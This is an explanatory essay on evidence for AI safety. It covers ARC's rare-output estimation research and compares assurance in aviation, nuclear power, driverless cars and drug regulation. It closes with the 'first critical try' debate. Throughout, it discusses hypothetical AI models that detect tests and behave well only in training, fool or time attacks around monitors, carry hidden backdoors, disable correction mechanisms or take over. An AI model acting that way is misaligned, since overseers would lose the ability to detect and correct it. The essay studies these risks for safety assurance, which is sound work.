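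The estimate is accurate only if the three conditions are independent. If the model contained a mechanism that made all three true together once in 100 million inputs, the real probability would be at least ten billion times the estimate, yet each condition on its own would be only about 1% more common. A deliberate plan would be a mechanism of this kind, so an estimate based on an explanation that missed the plan would be far too low.

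In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often small trained language models with one, two and four layers output rare tokens. A model would output each of these tokens for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random prompts of a certain type, such as strings of Spanish words. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times. The researchers ran each model over 4 billion times on each type of prompt to find the correct probabilities.

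One approach, importance sampling, favors prompts that make the token more likely and then corrects for this bias. If a prompt is 1,000 times as common in the biased sample as in the original one, a hit on it counts as a thousandth of a hit. The other approach works with the model's internal activations. Its best version splits the final activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part, so about 65,000 real runs yield over 4 billion imaginary ones.

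Both approaches beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did better. This was a mixed result for ARC, because importance sampling has to find prompts that trigger the output, so it would probably miss a behavior triggered only by a secret password. Wu and Hilton mention a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a deliberately scrambled summary of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a particular hash, but treating the hashes as random makes it easy to estimate how often that hash occurs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so a one-in-a-billion event might become nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance.

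ARC then turned to simpler networks, where it had a clear target: to match or beat random sampling with the same amount of computation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. The networks were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs followed a normal distribution (a bell curve).

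Their method never runs the network on an input. For a single ReLU unit whose input $z$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(z,0)]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.399.$$

An estimate from ten thousand random draws would typically differ from this by about 0.006. In a full network, the method calculates the average of each unit in a layer, how much each unit varies and how the units vary together. It then uses these figures to approximate the same figures for the next layer, and repeats this until it reaches the output.

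The best versions of the method were roughly 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, or about 328,000 weights. The advantage was around 1,000 times with two hidden layers, but with eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using about as much compute as 5,695 runs of the network, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million to within 30%. Sampling with the same compute would produce no such event 99% of the time.

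Wu and colleagues also prove that for any fixed depth, their method beats sampling once the network is wide enough, though the proof covers a simpler class of units than ReLU. The theorem concerns the method's average error over random networks, so it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for any particular network.

Trained networks are much harder, because training creates patterns that violate the assumptions behind the method. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 parameters and lists of two numbers, researchers calculated from the weights that it would fail about once in 13,000 lists. This was very close to the measured rate. The largest network they believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters.

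The next network ARC's researchers studied closely has 432 parameters and handles lists of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They found units that keep track of the largest number so far, and others that do the same while leaving out one of the numbers. But most of the remaining units had too many connections to untangle, and the researchers could not use what they knew to estimate the network's accuracy as well as sampling does. ARC would regard such an estimate as a major breakthrough. Gross and colleagues did prove a guarantee for a larger network, with 8,300 weights, but that network does an easier task in a single step, and the guarantee did not need to be tight.

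### What should the number measure?

Even if either method worked on a frontier model, someone would still have to choose what to prove or estimate. Gross and colleagues' approach applies to any score that people can define exactly. It is easy to define such a score for finding the largest of four numbers, but not for honesty. Their guarantees also concern averages, so a deceptive model could meet one and still lie in the rare cases where it mattered most.

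ARC's approach can use a less tidy definition, because any program that answers yes or no can serve as the definition. Wu and Hilton suggest counting code as buggy if GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether it contains bugs. For catastrophes, ARC imagines several copies of GPT-5 investigating whether a model's output is suspicious. ARC would then estimate the probability that this detector raises an alarm. Even a perfect estimate would leave out any catastrophe that the detector missed, and ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it. ARC has ideas for dealing with this problem but has concentrated on estimating the probability of an alarm.

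The result also depends on the distribution of inputs. To catch a model that behaves well only in training, Wu and Hilton propose a distribution broad enough to give every situation the model might meet in real use at least a tiny probability. Nobody would have to stage a convincing takeover opportunity, which is an important advantage over behavioral tests. But if real opportunities made up one in a trillion of these inputs, a model that seized every one would cause a catastrophe with a probability of only $10^{-12}$. The estimate would have to be precise enough to distinguish that from zero, and the definition of a catastrophe strict enough that a harmless model almost never met it by accident.

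A good estimate of this kind would show what a model does when it could get away with misbehaving, but not what it wants. That might be enough to decide whether to trust the model. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, hopes to learn more about the model's reasons. If researchers understood why a model's answers were accurate in training, they could predict when the answers would stop being accurate, for example because the model told the truth only when it believed it was in training. ARC has also considered flagging individual outputs that look good for the wrong reasons. One ARC researcher writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody has yet turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

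### From a few thousand weights to a trillion

The table compares the largest networks in this research with a model of a trillion parameters.

| Work | Network | Weights | How many times larger a trillion-parameter model is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | Trained transformer, one layer | About 8,300 | 120 million |
| Wu and Hilton | Trained transformer, four layers | Tens of millions | Tens of thousands |
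| Wu and colleagues | Untrained network, four hidden layers | About 328,000 | 3 million |
| ARC's largest trained network that it more or less fully understands | Finds the second-largest of three numbers | 32 | 31 billion |

Wu and Hilton's models come closest in size, but the best method for them was a search for triggering prompts rather than an explanation.

People couldn't write explanations for a trillion weights by hand, so ARC imagines one algorithm finding the explanations and another using them. The explanations would be in a formal language, and they might be as large as the network and just as unreadable to people. The first algorithm would record each piece of structure as it formed during training. ARC hopes this would take no more computation than the training itself, at most doubling the total.

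Watching training matters because examining the finished weights may not be enough. *A Mike's-Eye View* points out that most cryptographers believe someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. A network scrambled this way would defeat any method that examined only the weights, much like the planted backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described.

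This plan also gives up an attractive property of compact proofs, because ARC doesn't require the estimator to check whether an explanation is true. A false explanation could therefore produce a false estimate. ARC thinks this is acceptable if the algorithm that finds explanations is reliable on average over many training runs. That would be a kind of guarantee, but people would have to trust the whole process that produced the explanation.

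Real data raises a further difficulty, because no analysis of a model's weights can explain why "Obama" so often follows "Barack", an example from the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. The estimator would have to take some facts about the world as given. The ARC researcher thinks it is fine to learn these from samples, because nature, unlike the model, wasn't trained in a way that might reward fooling us. He adds that ARC has spent very little time on this problem, and that it doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate.

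Christiano, who has returned to lead ARC, says its success depends mainly on two bets. The first is that everything a computation reliably does has a good explanation, including the behavior of a model with trillions of parameters. He considers this very likely, since mathematicians and physicists have nearly always eventually explained surprising patterns. The second is that explaining what a network has learned isn't much harder than training the network to learn it. If so, a search similar to training could find the explanations. He puts the chance of this at less than 50%.

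He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He defends the project as a backup in case current alignment methods break down before AI reaches that level, and he puts the chance of that at 20% to 30%. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

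## What evidence do aviation, nuclear power and medicine accept?

None of these fields requires anyone to prove that a whole system is safe. Aviation and nuclear regulators expect engineers to know a great deal about how a design works, beyond what tests can show. Drug regulators often approve a drug even though nobody knows how it works, as long as controlled trials show that it is effective.

### What a clean record can show

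Suppose that a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. If some value of $p$ would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time, we can rule it out with 95% confidence. The largest value that we can't rule out satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

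Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1%.

European and American rules require catastrophic failures of a large airliner to be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean about once in a billion flight hours. They based this figure on accident records, which showed that airliners once had about one serious accident per million hours. Failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and they assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, so they allowed each one to happen about once in a billion hours.

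By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need three billion failure-free hours to show this by testing. Ten thousand aircraft flying day and night would take 34 years, and a significant design change could restart the count.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli drew the same conclusion for software in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is even stricter, allowing one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Engineers running 10,000 copies of such a system would wait 114 years on average to see the first failure. Butler and Finelli also examined some ways around the problem.

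One way to estimate a program's reliability is to extrapolate from how fast it improves as programmers fix it. In an earlier experiment, one program still failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix, but on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But each bug is rarer than the last, so finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

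Redundancy is another form of evidence. Three teams each write a version of the program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Independence is a reasonable assumption for hardware in separate boxes with separate power supplies, but programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

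Engineers can't establish by testing that the versions fail independently either. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in several billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for a hundred years and probably never see a joint failure. The same problem would affect a proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues to have several different AI models screen for malicious inputs, because models trained on similar data may well miss the same ones.

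Butler and Finelli thought that people would have to either accept less reliable systems or "give up the notion of experimental quantification". Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published a similar argument in the same year. They showed that if you start with no view about a system's failure rate and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, you should give it only even odds of running another 1,000 without a failure. They also doubted that the other evidence they considered, such as the quality of the development process, could support a figure like one in a billion.

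### Driving and crashing

Cars fail more often than airliners, so testing can show more about their safety. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are safe. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars do no worse. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

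That assumes no one dies. If the cars sometimes kill people, but 20% less often than human drivers, a company would need to drive them about 11 billion miles to have a good chance of demonstrating the difference, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock conclude that companies can't settle the question by test-driving before they sell the cars. They recommend simulations, focused tests, pilot projects, and regulations that change as evidence comes in, but they expect some uncertainty to remain.

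Ten years later, Waymo has almost reached the first of these distances. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, and the company calculates that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

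This is strong evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths alone, because at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have killed only about three people over that distance. More importantly, Waymo collected these miles by carrying passengers, so it had to decide that the cars were safe enough before it had the record that now supports the decision.

Waymo makes that decision with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The crash record later helps check whether the argument was sound. *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) describes confidence in a system's safety as the product of analysis, testing, monitoring and argument over the system's whole life. For example, a car's makers might argue that it is safe when its sensors have a certain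 range. The argument then depends on how well the car can detect that fog has reduced that range and respond safely.

The table applies the rule of three to four claims that regulators or companies might want to make with 95% confidence.

| Claim | Experience needed, without a single failure |
|---|---|
| A drug's side effect strikes fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients | 3,000 patients |
| A type of reactor suffers core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation | 30,000 reactor-years |
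| Driverless cars kill people no more often than American drivers did in 2013 | 275 million miles |
| An airliner suffers a particular catastrophic failure less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion flight hours |

A company can run a trial with 3,000 patients, but nobody can supply the other three before the product goes into use. People who want that much confidence in advance need another source for it.

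### Aircraft software

Engineers can measure the failure rate of a physical part such as a pump and combine it with the rates of other parts. They don't try to do this for software. Aircraft manufacturers instead follow DO-178C, a standard that the American industry body RTCA published in 2011. Regulators in the United States and Europe accept it as a way to show that software meets their rules. The standard assigns no failure rate to a program, however carefully it was developed.

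Engineers assign aircraft software a level based on what could happen if it failed. If the result could be catastrophic, the software is Level A and must meet 71 objectives. If the effect would be minor, it is Level D and must meet 26. Software that can't affect safety is Level E and has no objectives to meet.

Many of the objectives concern the link between the software's requirements and its code. Engineers write down the requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it, and test the code against it. They also trace the code back to the requirements, and must justify or remove any code that no requirement explains.

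At Level A, engineers also have to show that their tests exercised the code thoroughly. Suppose a program deploys the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. The engineers need a test in which both conditions hold, one in which only the first fails, and one in which only the second fails. Together these show that each condition can change the result by itself. With ten conditions, about 11 well-chosen tests can do this, while trying every combination would take 1,024. Choosing those tests requires someone who can read the code and see which conditions it contains.

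Aviation accepts formal proof as evidence about parts of a program but doesn't require it, even for the most critical software. DO-333, a supplement to the standard, allows manufacturers to replace some reviews and tests with proofs. Airbus used proofs in place of some tests of small units of code for its A380. A manufacturer that uses proofs this way still has to run tests on the computer that will fly.

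Nobody has shown that all this work justifies a claim of one failure in a billion hours. The reasoning is that more careful development leaves fewer mistakes. The safety record of airliners suggests that the method is good, but that record came afterwards, as Waymo's did.

The method also depends on correct requirements. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what its requirements specified, so proving that it met them would not have prevented the crashes. Aviation rules don't allow a single failure, however improbable, to cause a catastrophe. But Boeing had not classified a malfunction of this function as catastrophic, so it let the function rely on one sensor at a time.

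### Nuclear plants and bridges

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often reactors will melt down, because they can't wait for meltdowns to happen first. They list the events that could start an accident, work out which safety systems would then have to fail for a meltdown to occur, and calculate how likely that is.

Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. A plant loses its connection to the grid about three times a century. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50, and a steam-driven pump that fails one time in 20. If all three fail, the core overheats. Assuming independence, the yearly probability is

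$$0.03 \times 0.02 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 = 6\times 10^{-7},$$

or about once in 1.7 million years. No one could observe anything so rare, but people can measure each of the four numbers, because grids fail and generators refuse to start quite often.

The weak point is again the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose one in 20 generator failures has a cause that disables both generators, such as contaminated fuel. The probability that both fail then rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0014, and the risk of an accident more than triples. Engineers include such common causes in their calculations, but they have to think of them first. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the emergency generators at once.

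The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long used one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years as a benchmark. The world's nuclear power plants have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima severely damaged five reactor cores, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison is rough, because the reactors had very different designs and three of the five damaged cores were at one site, but it is a reason not to take calculated risks too literally.

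In addition to using the calculations, American regulators require nuclear plants to survive a set of specified accidents and to have several barriers between the fuel and the public. These rules give some protection against accidents that the calculations leave out.

Nuclear engineers also limit how reliable they need software to be. A shutdown system only has to work when something goes wrong, so engineers can measure how often it fails per emergency, and testers can simulate thousands of emergencies. If it handles 3,000 realistic ones correctly, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 1,000 for its failure rate. Butler and Finelli make a similar exception for systems that rarely receive an input and that people can test quickly. At Sizewell B in England, engineers backed up the computerized protection system with a simpler one that doesn't use computers, so the plant's safety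 doesn't depend on near certainty about the software.

In the 2019 Alignment Forum discussion of "proof-level guarantees", the participant who defended proof claimed that no engineering discipline gets most of its confidence from testing. On this view, engineers first understand the principles that govern a design, then test in case they have missed something. That describes nuclear plants and bridges fairly well.

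Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to show how much theory can achieve. They write that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that deeper theoretical understanding later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The modern figure is plausible. It comes from Wesley Cook's 2014 doctoral thesis, which estimated that about one American bridge in 4,700 collapses each year, or 0.2% per decade.

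The older figure is less reliable. It comes from the historian David McCullough, whose usual wording is that about forty bridges a year fell in the 1870s, or one for every four built. This appears to compare all bridges that fell, including old ones, with new ones built. If so, it doesn't show that a quarter of new bridges collapsed within ten years.

Theory is only one reason bridges have become much safer. Builders also replaced wood and iron with better steel, and governments began regular inspections. Engineers leave a margin for error, often by making a part about twice as strong as they expect it needs to be. This helps when the theory is slightly wrong, but it did not prevent the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940, when the wind twisted the deck in a way its designers had not considered.

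### Medicines that nobody can explain

Medicine is the best example of a serious field that doesn't demand understanding. Since 1962, American law has required the maker of a new drug to provide "substantial evidence" that it is effective, based on "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The maker must also show that the drug is safe enough for its intended use. The law doesn't require anyone to know how the drug works. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules require the label to describe the drug's mechanism if it is known, or state that it is unknown.

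Lithium is one such drug. The FDA approved it for mania in 1970, and its label still describes its mechanism as unknown. Another is levetiracetam, which the FDA approved for epilepsy in 1999. Researchers later identified a brain protein it binds to, but according to its label, exactly how it prevents seizures is still unknown. Doctors prescribe both drugs widely.

Doctors have good reasons to prefer trials to explanations. In the 1980s, they knew that people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and they had drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The mechanism seemed clear, so they prescribed the drugs. Then researchers ran a randomized trial of two of them, encainide and flecainide. After about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The doctors were right that the drugs suppressed irregular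 beats, but their understanding left out whatever was killing the patients. Someone who understands only part of an AI model could make the same kind of mistake.

Medicine has several ways to make up for not knowing how a drug works, and the most important is randomization. If chance decides who gets the drug, the two groups differ only by luck in age, diet and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. A large difference in their outcomes is then probably due to the drug, even if nobody knows how the drug caused it. The result applies most directly to patients like those in the trial.

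Drug trials also protect volunteers by starting with a low dose. Researchers first find the largest dose that does no visible harm to animals. They typically start volunteers on no more than a tenth of the equivalent human dose, then increase it gradually.

A first human dose based on animal tests can still be dangerous when a drug works in an unfamiliar way. In London in 2006, six men received an antibody called TGN1412 at about a five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in animals. All six suffered organ failure, though they survived. European regulators then advised researchers to consider how a drug acts when they choose the first human dose, especially if its action is new or poorly understood. So medical regulators sometimes ask for knowledge of mechanism, mainly when there is no evidence from human use.

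After a drug's approval, regulators and companies watch for harm that the trials were too small to reveal. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, or 10,000 cases among ten million users. Doctors report suspected side effects, and companies run further studies and can withdraw the drug.

A harmful drug can stay on the market for years before it is withdrawn. The FDA approved the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA scientist and his colleagues estimated that by then it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. People accept a system that allows such mistakes partly because the drugs it approves also save many lives, and partly because a harmful drug can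 be withdrawn once somebody notices the harm.

Drug trials also work because a drug such as lithium can't detect that it is being tested and act differently than it would in ordinary use, as a deceptive AI system might.

### Machine learning in the cockpit

Aviation regulators need new rules for machine learning because two of the checks used on ordinary aircraft software work poorly on neural networks. Engineers can trace a line of aircraft code to the requirement behind it, but they cannot do this for a particular weight in a network. Measuring how much of the code the tests run also means little. A simple network performs nearly the same multiplications and additions on every input, so a single test can run almost all of its code and reveal almost nothing about what it will do on the next input.

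The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made its first formal proposal for regulating AI in aviation in November 2025. It covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works together with them (Level 2), but not systems that act with little human involvement (Level 3), according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would fit the general framework to each area of aviation.

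In a 2026 summary of its approach, EASA asks for evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". Developers must define requirements, test whether the system meets them and how it responds to disturbances, and monitor its performance in use. They must also control how they collect, select and label data, and check that the data represent the conditions the system will encounter. All of this must connect to the safety assessment of the whole aircraft or service.

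The data requirements partly replace tracing code. Since developers can't justify each weight, they have to justify the data they trained the network on. The declared domain also makes the claim much narrower. If a company has shown that a camera system recognizes runways in daylight at certain airports, it can't use that evidence to claim that the system works in snow or on a different continent.

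EASA developed the proposal from its earlier concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which includes objectives for explainability, so that pilots get the information they need to use a system's output and engineers can investigate its behavior. These objectives require some understanding of the system, but far less than reverse engineering the network would. EASA and Collins Aerospace have also studied formal verification of neural networks. EASA treats such proofs as one possible source of evidence, as it does for ordinary software. It expects the new rules to maintain aviation's current level of safety.

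The Federal Aviation Administration, EASA's American counterpart, set out its general approach in a 2024 roadmap. It separates AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning afterwards, because existing approval methods assume that a system doesn't change after engineers assess it. It also wants to introduce AI in small steps and learn from low-risk uses before allowing riskier ones. In effect, the agency wants to build up a service record where mistakes do little harm. Soares doubts that this is possible for the tasks that worry him most.

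### What AI developers offer

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have begun to publish risk reports and safety cases of their own. They mostly argue that a model isn't capable of causing a particular disaster, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it is unlikely to try.

Arguments that a model is incapable of a given harm are the easiest to support with tests. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a safety case based on tests of a model's ability to act without its overseers noticing and to reason about its own situation. A model that fails such tests probably can't carry out a secret plan, whatever its goals. The argument resembles an engineer's claim that a small motor can't lift a heavy load. But it holds only if the model performs as well as it can in the tests, and it stops applying when a newer model passes them.

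Arguments about safeguards are closer to those for a nuclear plant, since a disaster requires both a model that tries to cause harm and a monitor that misses the attempt. But a capable model might choose to act when the monitor is most likely to miss it. The two failures would then not be independent, and multiplying their probabilities would far underestimate the risk.

Anthropic relies heavily on the remaining kind of argument. In its October 2025 pilot report on sabotage, it put the risk that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not completely negligible". In its 2026 risk report, it likewise based its judgment of "very unlikely" on what it had learned from earlier models, training and alignment assessments.

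Engineers in other fields would recognize most of this evidence. Experience with earlier models is like a service record, and knowledge of the training process is like the development record of aircraft software. A drug regulator would accept that nobody can fully explain the product, but would want trials that the model couldn't distinguish from ordinary use. A nuclear regulator would ask for component failure rates, which no one has for the parts of a neural network.

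A service record can also make people complacent. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case widely assumed it was "safe anyway", because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore missed serious hazards in the design, including the one that probably caused the fire. Anthropic has a much shorter record, and its product changes every few months.

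Aviation regulators use phrases much like Anthropic's, but they attach numbers to them. A "remote" failure happens between once in 100,000 and once in 10 million flight hours, and an "extremely improbable" one happens less than once in a billion. Engineers who disagree about whether a failure is remote can therefore compare their calculations. Without such numbers, two readers of a risk report could both accept "very unlikely" even if one takes it to mean 5% and the other takes it to mean one in a million.

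## Is AI different enough to justify a stricter standard?

If a stricter standard means demanding more confidence, Yudkowsky, the best-known AI pessimist, is far less strict than any aviation regulator. He would accept almost even odds that a powerful AI kills more than a billion people, while regulators want each type of failure that could destroy an airliner to happen at most about once in a billion flight hours. He thinks those odds are much better than the ones people now face, though still not good.

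He is strict about the kind of evidence. Test results and experience with earlier models do much to justify trust in a new airliner, but he thinks they would do very little to justify trust in a superintelligence. This view is reasonable only if AI differs from aircraft in a way that makes such evidence weaker.

### A product that works against its tests

A commenter on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) imagines a space capsule whose software contains a variable that is 1 during every test and 0 only when astronauts are aboard. Other parts of the software depend on this variable, and nobody can read the code. The commenter thinks AI differs hugely from almost every other field of engineering in this way, because rockets and cars don't try to work out whether they are being tested.

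For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized the official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. European regulators later added road tests but did not require carmakers to prove that their engines were clean.

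AI isn't the only product that can cheat on its tests, and more realistic tests can catch the cheating. But Volkswagen's software could only follow a rule that its programmers had written. A capable AI might recognize a more realistic road test too, and investigators would have no programmer to question about the rule. This difference grows as models get better at telling tests from real use.

Yudkowsky compares testing an AI to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. A thief would return the ten dollars and wait. People do trust others with billions without examining their brains, relying on references, audits, second signatures and the threat of prison. But these safeguards mostly assume that the bank and the courts will still exist after a theft, which may not be true if an AI could overpower everyone.

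### The first critical try

In item 3 of *AGI Ruin*, in the version that MIRI publishes, Yudkowsky starts from the claim that above some level of capability, an unaligned AI would kill everyone. For example, it might be able to design molecular machines and pay someone online to assemble them, or to hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Developers can learn a lot from weaker systems because people survive those systems' mistakes. But once a system is powerful enough, "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors", so whatever makes the first such system safe has to work before anyone has seen it work under those conditions.

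Yudkowsky thinks practically all of the danger comes from having no chance to try again after a disaster. If, after every disaster, people could go back four years and try again, he expects they would find out within a hundred years which ideas work. He also thinks they have little time, because he expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one can.

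The 2025 book describes the same problem as a gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals, and after it, the AI would succeed if it tried. "Ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap", Yudkowsky and Soares write, but they have to work after it.

Strong AI systems may differ from weak ones in ways that matter. A weak system has no real opportunity to replace its makers, so nobody can observe how it would handle one. Developers can try to provoke such problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky replies in items 12 to 14 that this helps only if they foresee all the dangerous problems, produce them in the laboratory, and find solutions that still work on the real ones.

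His 2026 essay adds examples from engineering. NASA built the Viking 1 lander so that engineers could correct its software by radio after it reached Mars. In 1982 they sent an update meant to protect its battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact. Engineers can't fix a mistake that disables their means of fixing it. Strategies like the one in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, which prioritizes catching and correcting misalignment even if nobody has solved alignment in general, could fail in a similar way, because a misaligned model might be able to disable whatever its developers would use to correct it.

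The Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, stopped communicating in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel had leaked through a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded. NASA had experience from earlier probes, had run tests on Earth and knew the relevant physics.

The loss of the Mars Observer also counts against relying on understanding, because NASA understood that probe far better than anyone understands a language model. Theory also failed in 1954, when designers expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 6 megatons and it yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react (Nielsen, *Which Future?*, 2026). Yudkowsky would agree that theory guarantees nothing. He denies ever having asked people to get everything right from pure theory, and he credits understanding with bringing the Mars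 Observer as close to success as it came.

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith separates two ideas that people often combine. The first is that you can't learn from a failure that kills you. This applies even to drinking bottled water, which might be poisoned, but nobody worries because the chance is tiny. The second is that you can't learn enough beforehand to avoid the failure. People did learn enough to land on the moon at the first attempt, by practicing in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones.

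If a failure would be irreversible, people should want more confidence that it won't happen, but irreversibility alone doesn't determine where that confidence should come from. To rule out practice as a source, Yudkowsky must also argue that practicing on weak systems is too unlike operating strong ones.

### Power by degrees

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, dispute that claim in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They see no reason to expect a sharp line between before and after, because there is a long continuum between an agent with no power and one that could easily take over the world. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily switch it off but it couldn't easily wipe out humanity either. The three argue that AI systems will pass through this middle range, where they can resist control in some circumstances and not in others,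 and that people will be able to observe problems and correct them.

They compare this to genetically engineering people to be smarter. After many generations, the enhanced people could defeat everyone else, but it would be odd to say that humanity had only one try at making the technology safe. They also point out that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. During that time, OpenAI released models, noticed problems and fixed them, without discovering a solution to alignment.

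Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered a version of this with a story about enslaving young dragons. In the story, it hardly matters how slowly the dragons grow, because once they mature they will act together to kill their captors. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would help make them safer. That is fair, but it doesn't answer the story's point that the dragons' behavior while they are small may be a poor guide to what they do later.

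A participant in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* also argues that moving continuously from one condition to another "does not change the need to generalize across them". In 1940, for example, German troops came through the Ardennes forest gradually, one battalion after another, but France had no time to rebuild its defenses between battalions.

The Microsoft example shows that there is a middle range of power, but not that lessons learned in that range will hold for the most powerful systems. Unlike an AI, Microsoft consists of people, nearly all of whom would refuse to help exterminate humanity, and it can't copy itself overnight. The improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 happened entirely among systems that couldn't have taken over the world. It shows that developers can fix problems they can see in models that can't stop them.

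But the rejoinder doesn't show that the lessons will fail. Another participant in the same discussion agrees that conditions where mistakes kill you differ from those where they don't, but thinks they might be similar in the relevant respects, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) likewise finds that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect such a clean break between AI systems that are safe to study and ones that aren't.

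So the two sides disagree mainly about how far lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones. One alignment researcher wrote in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that each level of capability brings some chance of a catastrophe that people can't undo, and that preparation with weaker AI can lower that chance substantially. Historical analogies can show that this preparation might not be enough, but not how much it helps.

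Some on MIRI's side also say that today's work is insufficient rather than irrelevant. The philosopher William MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover at between 1% and 40%. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he asked how anyone could be so confident that the work is insufficient, and another participant asked how anyone could be confident that it is sufficient. Both questions are fair, and together they suggest that nobody should be very confident either way.

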